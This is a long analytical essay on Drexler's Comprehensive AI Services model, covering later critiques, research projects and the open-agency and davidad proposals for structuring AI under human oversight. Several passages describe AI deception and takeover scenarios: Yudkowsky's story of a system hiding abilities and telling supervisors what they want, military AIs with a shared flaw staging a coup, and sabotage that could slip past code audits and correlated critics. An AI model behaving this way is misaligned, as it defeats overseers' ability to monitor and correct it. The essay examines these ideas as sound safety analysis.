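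The most useful exchange in the thread was about generality. One commenter predicted that more general designs would quickly replace AI systems built around tricks for a particular field, and thought CAIS supported this. Another was confused because they had understood CAIS to predict poor returns from general services. The first explained that CAIS predicts poor returns from a system that does every task, but not from general building blocks. Google Translate, for example, had replaced programs that analysed the grammar of each sentence with a network trained end to end. The method was more general, but the job was still translation. That distinction was clear enough in 2019, but large language models blur it because companies can build a model into a narrow product and users can also ask it directly for almost anything.

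The thread also quoted an older discussion about what evidence would support Yudkowsky's view that AI might improve explosively. One suggestion was a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex, and Hanson agreed that this was the right kind of evidence. The successive GPT models look somewhat like such a record, since they became more general as they grew. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an account closer to Hanson's picture when he told the interviewer Lex Fridman that GPT-4 came from "a lot of small wins", hundreds of separate improvements that looked like a single leap from outside.

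### A trillion dollars per task

Matthew Barnett, who writes about forecasting AI, posted *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* on LessWrong on 16 June 2023. He still agreed with much of the report, perhaps even its core, but thought it had neglected foundation models. He had taken the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computing power as they could, and that automation would spread from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive. He acknowledged that Drexler might not have intended this.

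Training from scratch makes sense when it costs little, as it mostly did in 2018. It becomes very wasteful when a model needs around 10²⁵ calculations to perform adequately. Adapting an existing foundation model to a particular job takes far less computing. Barnett illustrated the difference with invented prices. Suppose automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. For *N* tasks, the costs in billions of dollars are:

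separate models = 1,000 × *N*  
one adapted model = 999 + *N*

| Tasks automated | Separate models | One adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

The first task costs the same to automate either way, but each later one costs a thousandth as much with the general model. The economy could therefore go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything. Barnett pointed out that this would be one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted, even if no single agent took over the world.

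The size of the lump depends on prices that Barnett made up, and he noted that generality increases by degrees. He thought a model that could automate nearly everything might take between 10⁵ and 10¹⁰ times as much computing power as one that could automate a few valuable tasks. Some commenters expected adaptation to be harder than he did. One called GPT "very broad, but also very shallow" and still expected developers to build many specialised tools independently. Barnett also thought specialisation could survive because a general model costs more to run. A company that needs only translation will shrink the model as far as it can, while a company that wants an artificial chief executive may keep all of its breadth.

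One reader objected that Drexler had devoted a whole chapter to broad knowledge in systems with narrow tasks. Barnett replied that his own point was about the cost of training, not the breadth of knowledge. Drexler's recollection supports Barnett. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, posted that July, Drexler wrote that he had "envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services".

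Barnett also thought that very few companies could afford to train the best models, so development would be highly concentrated. Another commenter remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole collection of services on one floor of DeepMind's building. The report had left open who would own the services, so concentration adds to its picture of the future without contradicting it.

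Shared ancestry among AI systems is a more serious problem for the report's model. If most important systems are modified versions of a few base models, a flaw in one base model can turn up throughout the economy. Barnett thought this risk might be roughly offset because a few developers are easier to control. One commenter was more worried, and imagined a country whose military AI systems all had the same fault, which led them to stage a coup. Systems with unrelated faults could stop one another, but somebody would have to develop them first. Central control helps only with flaws that the developer finds. Drexler's plan to have AI systems criticise one another also depends on critics that do not all miss the same things.

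Another commenter thought Barnett was too gentle. As they read it, CAIS needs people to reduce their supervision of each part of the economy gradually, as they come to trust the systems there. It also needs an economy slightly more sophisticated than anything general AI can do, so that a rogue system has few opportunities and investors have little reason to build general AI. The commenter thought foundation models probably broke both conditions, though they might be recoverable. The worry is reasonable, because a model that becomes competent at many jobs at once leaves little time to build trust in it one job at a time.

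### Had Yudkowsky forecast better?

Barnett had credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of "one huge system that acts as a unified entity". A commenter thought Barnett had this backwards and that Yudkowsky's 2017 Facebook comment was the better forecast. In Yudkowsky's story, a company tries to train a research AI to obey orders safely. Nobody can read the system's preferences in its networks, a safer version is much less powerful, and the developers patch each piece of misbehaviour they notice. Eventually the system learns what its supervisors want to hear, hides some of its abilities and improves itself until it controls everything.

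Barnett credited Yudkowsky with expecting opaque systems, because Drexler had probably exaggerated how transparent services would be. But he said that opacity had been fairly obvious in 2017, and that he had not yet seen significant evidence of models plotting in real training runs. He also expected AI to improve by helping human researchers, who would gradually become unnecessary, rather than by one network changing parts of itself. The commenter replied that everyone expected AI to assist researchers first, so Drexler deserved no special credit. It would therefore be weak evidence for CAIS if AI did a large share of AI research. Stronger evidence would come from seeing whether many bounded systems do the research or one system directs its own development.

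Barnett and the commenter argued mostly about the word "unified". The commenter noted that copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, so they had no obvious basis for forming rival factions. Drexler had described an economy of AI products that people could combine like tools, whereas the field had produced "three big labs with three big foundation models". Barnett accepted that the copies were evidence against Drexler's view, but he said GPT-4 was not coordinating with other copies of itself to achieve anything and was "just a bounded service".

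These positions are compatible. Copies of GPT-4 had the same knowledge and behavioural tendencies, but they did not act together on a plan. Drexler's forecast fits the first point poorly and the second well, though the commenter thought the second was temporary. Companies were already trying to turn language models into agents. The two discussed betting on what would happen and checking again in two years. The commenter also said that a world with millions of differently trained versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, would favour Drexler's view, but saw no sign of it.

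Another reader warned against judging a forecaster by listing hits and misses. The reader argued that predicting the continued use of deep learning counts as a success only if other forecasters expected something else. Barnett agreed, but thought an even bigger problem was that people rarely make predictions clear enough to score.

### Drexler's own review

Drexler published his review on 10 July 2023, less than a month after Barnett's post, and covered most of the report section by section. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts of the review's summaries. Drexler thought that the abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

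Drexler's distinction between learning and acting held up best. A language model learns a great deal about chemistry or human motives by predicting text, without trying to achieve anything in the world. Drexler thought this reduced the need to train AI through long practice in lifelike environments, which he considered more hazardous than training on particular tasks. This partly answers Scott Alexander's worry that such practice might produce humanlike drives, but the answer is weaker if developers later reward a model for succeeding at long tasks.

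Drexler found that AI was also helping to build AI, as he had predicted. Language models were producing training data for other language models. In a method called constitutional AI, a model's own judgements replaced some of the human feedback that developers use to make models helpful and harmless. The extremely fast improvement he had discussed in 2019 had not yet occurred. He had also predicted that AI would learn what people approve of, and he wrote that this had happened. A system trying to serve people could now find out that they would object to forced brain surgery, even if the surgery made them happier.

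Drexler was surprised by how many services one technology could supply, including translation, summaries, conversation, personal assistance, medical answers, programming and internet search. He argued that this supported his model because "generality facilitates specialization". Developers can give a general model a focused role through further training or written instructions, and the focused version can be cheaper and more reliable. He thus defended the idea that AI will do bounded jobs, but gave up the idea that a different system will do each one.

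Drexler weakened his claims about complexity and the difficulty of building general agents, and he was franker about goals than many of his defenders. He still believed that superintelligent systems need not have long-term goals, but called the news from language models "far from reassuring". A model that can imitate many kinds of people can also play an AI that wants to conquer the world, and in doing so it may become one. Unlike the translator in his report, a language model can pick up a character's motives from a prompt, whatever its developers trained it to do.

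He also qualified his claim that strong optimisation discourages waste. Language models did face pressure to become smaller and cheaper, but better models attracted more use, so companies ran more copies and consumed more resources in total. He thought competition among AI systems could also encourage agentlike behaviour over time, much as natural selection does, and that AI could evolve quickly.

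Drexler's review does not squarely address one failure. He had told his London audience that skills such as organic chemistry and ancient Greek share no measure of success, but predicting text turned out to be one. The same training teaches a model to continue both a chemistry paper and a passage of Greek. In his comment on the relevant section, he said only that reinforcement learning had benefited from broad earlier training and that the resulting systems remained specialised in practical use. This was a larger mistake than his review suggests, because his argument against one system with very broad abilities had depended heavily on there being no common target.

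Drexler still knew of "no persuasive argument" that powerful unified agents were more valuable or safer than combinations of focused ones. He expected the best language systems to use several models. The most versatile services, he thought, would interpret what people want and direct other models. They would come to work much like well-behaved general agents, but their structure would make them easier for people to monitor and correct. He expected misuse by people to be the main danger.

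### Speed and money

Readers of the review soon debated whether unified agents would have a military advantage. One thought they would win conflicts because they could complete the cycle military planners describe, of observing, making sense of a situation, deciding and acting, faster than a group of separate systems. People would build unified agents anyway, as Drexler admitted, so this reader wanted trustworthy ones to guard against the rest. Another answered that soldiers want reliable equipment, and that a system that modifies itself would fail acceptance tests because the product in use would no longer be the one engineers had tested. A third thought that officers would rather have many cheap drones than the cleverest possible robot dog.

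The first reader replied that speed did not require self-modification, only a system that kept the whole situation in view and made decisions based on it. Someone else added that each side would want to automate a little more than its rival, until both had automated everything. That argument is harder for Drexler to answer than the one about testing, because testing standards restrain a country that has time to apply them, and a country that expects to lose may lower them.

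One commenter agreed that services could do everything useful in the economy, but thought they would not satisfy an owner who just wanted more money. The commenter expected such an owner to pay a great deal for an agent that could be told to make money however it chose, with little supervision. Drexler had already identified this as an especially hard case in 2019.

A reader of Barnett's post imagined Drexler responding that an agent with no special advantage would try a standard strategy, compete with a million others doing the same, and earn no more than an ordinary investment. Only people with some private advantage, such as an established business or expert knowledge, would earn more, and they would be supervising their systems. The reader wasn't convinced, because people can also make money from crime. If AI helped people commit fraud more than it helped banks detect it, the open-ended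 agent would be profitable. Another commenter pointed out that if everybody used the same model, a false news story could mislead all the copies into the same trade, and whoever planted the story would profit.

Both arguments explain why somebody might want an AGI agent even if services were better for society. Drexler's claim that such agents offer no compelling value is most plausible when applied to total output, and much less plausible when applied to what a single general or investor could gain.

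### The position in December 2026

The later record is easier to assess after separating what Drexler predicted from what he said was possible:

| Claim in the 2019 report | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems will supply specialised services | A few general models supply many services | Mostly failed |
| Very different skills gain little from shared training | Text prediction teaches many of them together | Failed for skills that models can learn from text |
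| AI can learn without acting on goals | Models gain broad knowledge from text | Held |
| AI will improve AI without one system rewriting itself | Models produce data and feedback for other models | Held, but rival views allow for it |
| AGI agents will add little value | Companies sell agents that mostly do assigned jobs | Too loose to score |
| Services can come before AGI agents | People still disagree about what would count as one | Hard to falsify |

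Research from 2026 shows how the first prediction failed while part of the larger picture held up. The teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested divided each job among copies of one model, and the specialists in *Economy of Minds* succeeded mainly because of their focused instructions. This division of labour resembles Drexler's picture, but the agents share an underlying model, much as his critics forecast. These results also fall short of what Barnett's opponent said would favour Drexler, because the agents were made different by their instructions rather than by separate training.

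Drexler considers events since 2023 favourable to his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of two years of his later essays, he wrote that systems with many components had become dominant and that coordinating them had become central. He described "agentic" workflows (the quotation marks are his) as a way of organising focused tasks. This is a fair description of how many companies use AI, but someone who expects unified agents could describe the same products as early versions of them. For example, a program that spends a day writing software, chooses its own steps and then stops fits Drexler's definition of a service, but almost anyone else would call it an agent.

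Tomašev and colleagues are more cautious in their December 2025 paper on patchwork AGI. They distinguish AI agents that join as a group, like the staff of a corporation, from agents that interact within a larger system, like traders in a financial market. They cite Drexler for the second arrangement, in which prices and other signals can produce abilities that no participant has alone. They argue only that AGI *may* first appear this way, so the citation shows that Drexler's model is still useful for thinking about AI but doesn't show that its forecast came true.

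Drexler's later position is also harder to test. According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, he doesn't rule out agentic systems but thinks "they need not be on the critical path" to AI that transforms the world. An agent that transformed the world would not refute this, because people could still have got there without one. A commenter on the essay complained that Drexler ignored important questions others raised, and remembered him doing the same in the original CAIS discussion. The essay's author guessed that Drexler did not think he was the best person to answer them and found them a distraction from his main message.

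Other people can still make the report's claims easier to test. McCluskey did this for modularity by counting the trained parts of a self-driving car. The same could be done with his warning sign for agents, which is that developers have to give AI broad, open-ended goals to stay competitive. Someone could track how many systems companies run with no set task or end date, and whether those companies earn more than rivals whose systems finish a job and stop. If they consistently did, that would be strong evidence against Drexler's claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value.

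## Who turned the services idea into research projects?

Vojta Kovařík and five colleagues searched the services model for a technical problem to study during a research programme in 2019 and 2020. They weren't sure how to define the basic concepts, how to model the problems, or even what the problems were. Over the next few years, several other people also tried to turn Drexler's idea into research. Most of them wrote proposals, but two people built a small prototype and a group in Prague obtained funding.

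### Systems that include people

Kovařík collected the group's ideas in a long document and introduced it in a forum post. In *AI Services as a Research Paradigm*, Kovařík (2020) credited Drexler's report with "a lot of useful insights" but wrote that it put "less emphasis on how to use the service framework for technical research".

The group broadened Drexler's framing to include services that fall well short of doing everything, because AI might transform the world before it becomes comprehensive. They also included people, since a company or government department can be seen as a cluster of services.

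The document's abstract model treats each service as something that takes inputs, produces outputs and trains on a loss function, which measures how bad its outputs are. The services are linked, and people can provide some of them. Suppose one service types up a doctor's dictation, a second summarises the text, and a nurse acts on the summary. If the first writes 50 milligrams where the doctor said 15, the second can summarise the text perfectly and have a very low loss, but the nurse will still give the wrong dose. Preventing errors from spreading like this was one of Kovařík's research problems. Others included many services failing at once, services blackmailing people or one another, and unwanted agency emerging.

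Rohin Shah objected to the document's definitions. It defined a task as getting from a starting state to one of several desired end states, and Shah pointed out that both becoming supreme ruler of the world and twitching randomly would count. Kovařík suggested that the problem might be the definition of a service. A system could build someone a house by asking routine questions, choosing a standard design and calling on other services, or it could do it much as an agent would. He was willing to count a twitching robot as a service, though one that nobody would pay for. Shah didn't mind which definition was at fault, but thought that together they missed the essential difference between a service and an agent. That is a serious problem for a research programme about services, and Drexler's own definition has a similar weakness.

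Shah also thought most of the research questions were about designing a good society that can handle new technology. Economists and political theorists could work on unemployment, for example. He wished Kovařík had not written the document with AI researchers in mind. Michael Dennis, another commenter, replied that designing a good society was the main point of CAIS. He argued that human societies needed a lot of work and many failures before they functioned, and that societies of AIs would too. Laws and contracts would not be enough, because somebody would have to make AI systems respond to them as people do, and only AI researchers could do that. Kovařík thought Dennis was concerned with the parts of the system that are mostly AI, and Shah with the parts that are mostly human.

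Later experiments partly support Dennis's view. In 2026, researchers tested teams of AI agents with reviewers, group chats and a safety lead. These are all sensible ideas from human organisations, but the researchers had to run the agents to find out which one worked.

Kovařík's suggestions for further work included finding a formal definition of agency to distinguish an AGI agent from a fully automated collection of services, and turning Drexler's claims about incentives into hypotheses that people could examine one at a time. He also wanted people with the right expertise to connect services to older fields such as law. He was more cautious about AI ethics, where a clumsy approach might put people off the subject and damage the reputation of work on AI risk.

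### Services that work for one customer

Remmelt Ellen's November 2020 post, which LessWrong lists as *Delegated agents in practice*, starts from Drexler's definition of services and argues that his report neglects "delegated agents", which act on a particular person's behalf. The more a company adapts a service to one customer's needs, the more that customer's copy resembles an agent. If customers want more personal services and companies get better at providing them, services should become more agentlike even if nobody sets out to build an agent.

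Ellen's example was Asana, a company that was turning its task-management software into an assistant that allocates work and prepares documents. Ellen's counterexamples were broadband suppliers, which gain little from personalising what they sell, and companies funded by advertising, which may struggle to win enough trust to act for their users. Ellen recommended research on programs that negotiate for people, because they are a fairly simple test of whether a system can learn what its user wants, earn the user's trust and consider the long term.

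This pressure also affects Drexler's safety measures. He wanted services to remember little between jobs, but a personal assistant is useful largely because it remembers. Ellen called the post speculative and wrote it partly to get comments before a short talk that December. The post received seven points on LessWrong.

### A student's agenda and a group in Prague

Olivia Lee (2021) treated Drexler's model as both a plausible forecast and a good plan in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, a paper for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Lee argued that most earlier safety work had assumed a single AGI, and recommended four areas of research: testing services in simulations, making them easier to understand, monitoring them in use, and hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one system divides a job among others and rewards them for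 completing their parts.

In Lee's example of how monitoring might work, one service plans a route and predicts the journey time, and another compares the prediction with the actual time. If the gap grew, engineers would know that the world had changed since training and that the route planner needed retraining.

The paper is less convincing about the dangers. Lee expected services to develop at a slow or medium pace because no service would improve itself, but Drexler thought automated research could make progress very fast even without self-improving services. Lee also relied on clearly defined channels between services, but Shah had doubted that these would remain as services became more integrated. The system that divides up the work in the fourth area resembles the overseer that Richard Ngo worried about.

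Jan Kulveit, one of Kovařík's five colleagues, turned the idea into a longer-term research project. In 2022, he and Tomáš Gavenčiak started the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague, supported by the university and a non-profit organisation. One of the three central projects in the group's announcement, "Ecosystems of AI services", was "inspired by parts of Drexler's 'Comprehensive AI Services'". It concerned a world in which no single agent is strong enough to take over, including which kinds of system competition would favour and how harmful patterns might arise across many services. Kulveit's box inversion hypothesis deals with the same questions. The group said it was "fully funded" and would be hiring researchers, although the money covered all its work, not just the services project.

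Eliezer Yudkowsky was scathing in the comments on *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*. He thought that getting one AI to do what its developers want was far harder and more lethal than any problem between other parts of society, and had almost nothing in common with those problems. He thought people were turning to easier questions because nobody knew how to make progress on the hard one. A member of the group replied that Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps in AI ability, whereas they expected gradual change. The member argued that if the most powerful AI remained weaker than the rest of the world combined, the rest of the world would have to coordinate to stop anyone from creating an unbounded superintelligent agent. Another reader shared Yudkowsky's reaction but did not think the disagreement depended on whether change was gradual.

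The group moved on to broader questions. In the May 2024 podcast episode *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) described Kulveit's work as an attempt to understand systems of people and AIs mathematically. AI services were not among the episode's main topics, which included hierarchical agency (how agents such as companies relate to the smaller agents inside them) and active inference (a theory of how brains perceive and act).

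### Code that people can read

Drexler accepted that people might never understand how a service works internally. In November 2023, a LessWrong user called acabodi posted *Eliciting Latent Knowledge in Comprehensive AI Services Models*, which connected Drexler's model with a problem that this opacity creates. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI system to report what it knows, when training may only have taught it to give answers that people accept. A chemistry service might correctly report that a compound is strong but leave out that it is poisonous. A supervisor who could read every message between services would still not learn about the poison. The post received six points and no comments.

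Five months later, in *Constructability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon, two researchers at a French AI safety centre, suggested making the services themselves readable. They wanted "to promote an approach like Comprehensive AI Services", with many specialised systems that people can combine. A household robot might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. Language models would write these functions as ordinary computer code, and people and other programs would review each change before accepting it.

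Segerie and Gédéon's best precedent for readable AI systems was Stockfish, a chess program that used no deep learning before 2020. Its rating had risen by more than 700 points while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines, so a program can become superhuman while staying short enough to read. But people had not managed to write comparable programs for Go or image recognition, and a central uncertainty for Segerie and Gédéon was whether readable systems could match large neural networks at such tasks.

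They tested the idea on photographs of flowers, mostly daisies. Instead of training one network on whole pictures, they trained tiny networks to recognise petals, the disk in the middle, leaves and stems. Another combined petals and disk into a flower head, and a last one combined the flower head with the leaf and stem. The four part detectors had 960 parameters each and the two combining networks had 25 each, which makes 3,890 in total:

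| System | Parameters | Correct answers | Errors per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six small networks | 3,890 | 76% | 24 |
| One network trained as a whole | about 1,000 | 92% | 8 |

Half the pictures showed the flower, so guessing would have scored 50%. The modular system clearly worked, but it made three times as many errors as the integrated one, with almost four times as many parameters. This agrees with Shah's view that integrated systems perform better at a given task, although one class of flower is a very small test. Segerie and Gédéon could, however, replace the petal detector with another they had trained separately without noticeably reducing accuracy, an advantage that Drexler would have liked.

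In their Manifund appeal for money, *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, Gédéon reported the more worrying result that even a very simple combining network could adapt to a part that had learned the wrong task. For example, if a petal detector actually responds to anything white, the combining network may learn to use that, and the whole system still performs well. Good overall performance therefore doesn't prove that each part does its labeled task, so people would have to test the parts separately.

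The safety plan has a larger gap, because an AI able to write all this code would itself be a powerful and opaque neural network. Segerie and Gédéon therefore wanted an international agreement to keep such systems inside laboratories. People would then have to audit the AI's code. A commenter on *Constructability* cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. The commenter argued that a complete defence would have to catch every bug, since deliberate sabotage can look like an honest mistake.

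The next step was to extend the method to five randomly chosen kinds of image and then to a small language model. One backer on Manifund offered support but expected the project to fail, and was most interested in whether several smaller models could replace one large one. The appeal raised no money, but Gédéon published the prototype's scripts and data.

### Taking an agent apart

*Decomposing Agency*, posted in July 2024, returned to Kovařík's question about what separates a service from an agent. The post calls Drexler's work "a major source of inspiration" and thanks him for conversations and comments. It does not single out the 2019 report, so it is better evidence of Drexler's influence than of the report's.

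The post identifies four things an agent needs. It has goals, it understands its situation, it can plan, and it can act. A person does all four, but different systems can also supply them, as this table of everyday examples shows:

| Example | Goals | Understanding the situation | Planning | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client asks a coach for advice | Client | Client | Coach | Client |
| A patient follows a doctor's advice at home | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Patient |
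| An employee builds a website to order | Employer | Both | Both | Employee |
| A doctor treats a patient in a coma | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

Suppose an AI that has learned which recommendations lead to good results replaces the doctor in the second row. The patient wants to get better and describes the symptoms. The AI interprets the test results and recommends a treatment, and the patient decides whether to take it. The AI does the difficult thinking, but it doesn't itself want the patient to recover and can't give the treatment. In the last row, the AI would also act, and the patient could no longer refuse.

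The safety of this approach depends on whether a system can plan well without acquiring goals. The post argues that this should be possible in principle, since people can work out how a burglar would enter their house without wanting to burgle it. It concedes that developers might struggle to build a strong planner without accidentally giving it a goal, and that users might suspect them of doing so on purpose. Separating the functions makes such a goal easier to contain, but a planner with a hidden goal could still recommend treatments that served it.

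A commenter doubted that the functions separate so neatly. They argued that a good planner often needs to find out more before it can continue, so its understanding depends on its goals and on what it can do. They expected parts that had developed together to work better than parts from different sources, and cited bureaucracies as evidence. Ngo made a similar complaint, that many tasks do not divide well.

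The post had 157 points by June 2026, more than Shah's summary of Drexler's report. The LessWrong moderators also curated it, though the moderator who announced this disagreed with parts of it. About a year after it appeared, a co-author wrote that it asked "a lot more questions than it's answering" and that they had not made much more progress on the answers. They had found it most useful for avoiding confused assumptions about future AI.

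### Why so little followed

Shah noticed in 2020 that few people had built on Drexler's report. According to Shah's summary, Kovařík thought this was because nobody could define tasks and services precisely enough to do research with them. The later projects support this explanation. The flower experiment could go ahead because its parts had measurable tasks, while *Decomposing Agency* offered better distinctions but no way to measure them.

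The work also didn't clearly belong to any one discipline. It was too technical for most economists, and Shah thought much of it was too broad to concern AI researchers in particular. Foundation models then changed the field, and Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* showed that by 2023, someone starting a project on services would have had to revise Drexler's model first.

By June 2026, LessWrong's index of posts on AI services listed only one from after 2024, the January 2026 guide to reading Drexler. But the index depends on users to label posts, and it omits the December 2025 paper by DeepMind researchers that cites Drexler's model. Researchers have gone on to test some of the problems on Kovařík's list, such as many AI systems making the same mistake at once, but they describe their subject as teams or markets of AI agents.

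## How did AI services lead to the open-agency proposals?

Drexler kept developing the idea. In February 2023 he argued that people should organise powerful AI as an "open agency", which divides work into separate jobs, as an institution does, instead of giving it all to a single agent. Two months earlier, David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by davidad, had published a far more mathematical design under almost the same name. That design grew into a British research programme with a £59 million budget.

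### An agency instead of an agent

Large language models gave Drexler a new starting point. A model can write twenty answers to the same prompt, and the user can discard nineteen of them. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposed treating plans the same way. A model that understands the world well can draft a plan without having the goal of getting it adopted. Other models criticise the drafts, people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan. Drexler thought a single agent was fine for quick, narrow jobs such as driving, and proposed the open agency for long jobs that combine many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

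Suppose a health ministry wants to vaccinate people against a new strain of influenza. Its staff write the goal into a prompt, along with a budget, a deadline and the side effects they would accept. Several models propose plans. One plan uses an mRNA vaccine for all adults, another uses an older kind of vaccine that doesn't need freezing, and a third starts with hospitals and care homes. Other models then look for faults. One finds that the mRNA plan needs freezers that half the country's clinics don't have, and another estimates how many people would die under each plan. The ministry reads the comparison and chooses the older vaccine, with hospitals and care homes first.

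Once the plans are written, different systems carry them out. One system designs the vaccine, another schedules production and another organises a clinical trial, each with its own budget and end date. Separate systems assess the results. If the trial shows that a second dose causes too many fevers, they tell the ministry, which can ask for new plans before the factory makes the remaining doses. A mistake should then delay the programme by a few weeks or waste a batch of vaccine, and the programme can recover.

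A single agent told to end the epidemic might keep its plan hidden inside a neural network and would judge its own success. In an open agency, the plan has to be in a form that other systems can follow, and Drexler thought a badly explained plan was a good candidate for rejection. Limits on time and money also leave less opportunity to gather power.

This partly answers Wei Dai's worry about a plan to cure cancer. If the plan included a step such as hiding laboratories from regulators, a critic could object before any system carried out that step. But somebody still has to build critics that notice such steps.

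### One model, many roles

The 2019 report described a loose, fairly flat collection of services, in which each new job went to whichever services suited it. An open agency has more stable patterns of delegation, as an organisation with departments does. Drexler had expected specialised systems to do specialised work, but he later stressed that systems can divide up work without each being competent only at its own part. The same very capable model could draft a vaccine plan in one role and criticise it in another.

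In a follow-up that March, Drexler called such an arrangement a "role architecture". He argued that even if one model can do everything, dividing its work into roles adds transparency at little expense, because the same model can fill every role and even help design the arrangement. Two similar roles may need only different prompts, and extra checks require computer time rather than paid staff. He also thought that the success of simple, integrated designs in machine learning was a lesson about how to build models, and did not imply that people should give a model a complicated job in one piece.

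This makes Drexler's position much easier to defend. Shah had objected that integrated networks would outperform modular ones, but a role architecture divides the system by job, and each part can be an integrated network. Ngo's objection that many jobs do not divide neatly still applies.

Drexler thought it would be enough if the models usually did roughly what people wanted, without being perfectly aligned. Microsoft's Bing chatbot and ChatGPT had both misbehaved when people deliberately provoked them, but those systems had to handle anything anyone typed. A model with one known task, known inputs and no memory of earlier runs is harder to provoke. The structure around it would also limit the damage from any one mistake.

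Using one model for everything makes the critics less useful, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three critics misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. Now suppose that 5% of dangerous flaws fall into a blind spot that all three share because they run on the same model. The share of flaws that gets through is then:

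0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2³ ≈ 5.8%

That is about seven times as many, and adding more critics cannot bring the figure below 5%. In the world Drexler imagined in 2019, separately trained services would have supplied much of the variety automatically. In a role architecture, developers have to create it by training or prompting the critics differently or by using models from different companies.

Drexler has kept this view in his essays since 2024, but many of the AI agents that companies sell combine several roles. A coding agent that plans, writes and tests a program is checking its own work unless somebody adds a separate critic.

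### Speed, cost and choice

Readers of the 2023 post doubted that an open agency could act fast enough to defeat a hostile AI, or cheaply enough to compete with an ordinary one. A defender answered that AI systems could do the evaluation as well as the planning, so people would not have to approve every step. The defender also guessed that running many systems to check one another would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. Companies might pay for the extra hardware where a serious error could bankrupt them.

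The reply about speed gives up part of the design's appeal, because Drexler wanted people to make the important choices. How much those choices slow a project depends on the job. Five decisions of two days each hardly matter in a vaccine programme that takes 300 days, but they would double the length of one that took ten. During a cyberattack, there would be no time for even one such decision. Drexler's design is therefore most convincing for the slow, complicated projects he had in mind, and it will suit fewer of them as AI speeds up the rest of the work.

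Another commenter doubted that drafting many plans and picking one contributes much. Picking one plan out of *N* conveys log₂ *N* bits of information about what people want. Even if someone could read four billion plans, the choice would convey only:

log₂(4,000,000,000) ≈ 32 bits = 4 bytes

A plan for an advanced task might contain thousands of bytes. The commenter suggested showing people two plans at a time and using each answer to improve the next pair. The same four billion plans would then provide about two billion bits. The criticism is fair if people only choose among plans, but in Drexler's design they also write the goal, read the critics' reports and revise the plan as results come in. Those steps probably do more than the number of drafts to fit the plan to people's wishes.

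A third objection was that Drexler had compared a well-run agency with a badly designed agent. Developers can also give a single agent a budget and make it write out its plans. Organisations, too, can be hard to redirect. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and even ant colonies keep pursuing goals that none of their members controls. Someone also worried that the parts of an agency would compete for larger budgets even if they were all honest. A defender replied that deception leaves a record and that people would stop using any model they caught deceiving them, but this doesn't address competition among honest parts.

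One reader, who had found the 2019 report compelling, thought studies of human organisations could help. In 2021 this reader had written a post comparing AI roles with the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials have fixed responsibilities and follow written rules. This is a small but clear documented case of influence. Roman Leventov later applied the open agency model to AI regulation, in a November 2023 post that LessWrong lists under AI services.

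Drexler did not claim that open agencies would stop other people from building dangerous agents. He thought the world would need systems that together made catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, and that people might struggle to cooperate on this.

### A design that depends on proof

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad aimed to end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI, and to do so without creating new dangers. He wanted a mathematical proof that a powerful system was safe, rather than relying on AI critics to decide.

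The work starts with a world model, a formal description of how the relevant parts of the world behave. AI services help scientists write it, and people check every change, as programmers review one another's code. Other services help people write rules, in the model's language, for what they want to avoid. Some of these services search for outcomes that satisfy all the rules but that people would still hate.

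An AI system then looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that works well in the model. A checking program has to prove that the policy stays within the agreed limits. Other AI systems can speed this up by suggesting where to look for a proof, but a bad suggestion cannot make the checker accept a false proof. If several policies pass, a bargaining procedure selects one that balances the interests of the people involved, and their representatives decide whether to use it. The policy runs for a limited time and hands detailed jobs to smaller systems with even shorter time limits.

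Scientists often don't know exact probabilities, so the world model contains a whole set of possible probability distributions, *C*. The proof has to show that the risk of harm is acceptable under every one of them:

P(harm) ≤ ε for every P in *C*

Here ε is the highest risk that people have agreed to accept. Suppose the ministry has chosen a vaccine that must stay frozen on its way to a remote clinic, and that at most 0.5% of deliveries may spoil. Scientists know only that a freezer fails on between 1% and 4% of trips. A plan with one freezer does not pass, because the risk could be 4%. Adding a backup freezer reduces the worst case to 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%, so that plan passes. But the calculation assumes that the freezers fail independently. If both run off the same battery, that assumption is wrong and the real risk could still be 4%, even though the proof contains no mathematical error.

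The approach also requires people to find a short list of rules that is enough to prevent disaster. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, gives his example of noise. You can know that your hearing is safe below 80 decibels without understanding music. Davidad hoped that similar limits could prevent catastrophes without a complete account of human values. If his main assumptions were wrong, he expected this to show up before anyone used the system, so the project would fail without causing a disaster.

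### What davidad took from Drexler

| Question | Drexler's open agency | davidad's architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | People choose among plans and revise them as work proceeds | People agree on limits, a procedure proposes a policy, and their representatives approve it |
| What do systems verify? | Whether plans look sound and results match expectations | Whether a policy provably stays within the limits |
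| What must people trust? | That critics are varied and people choose well | The world model, the limits and the proof checker |

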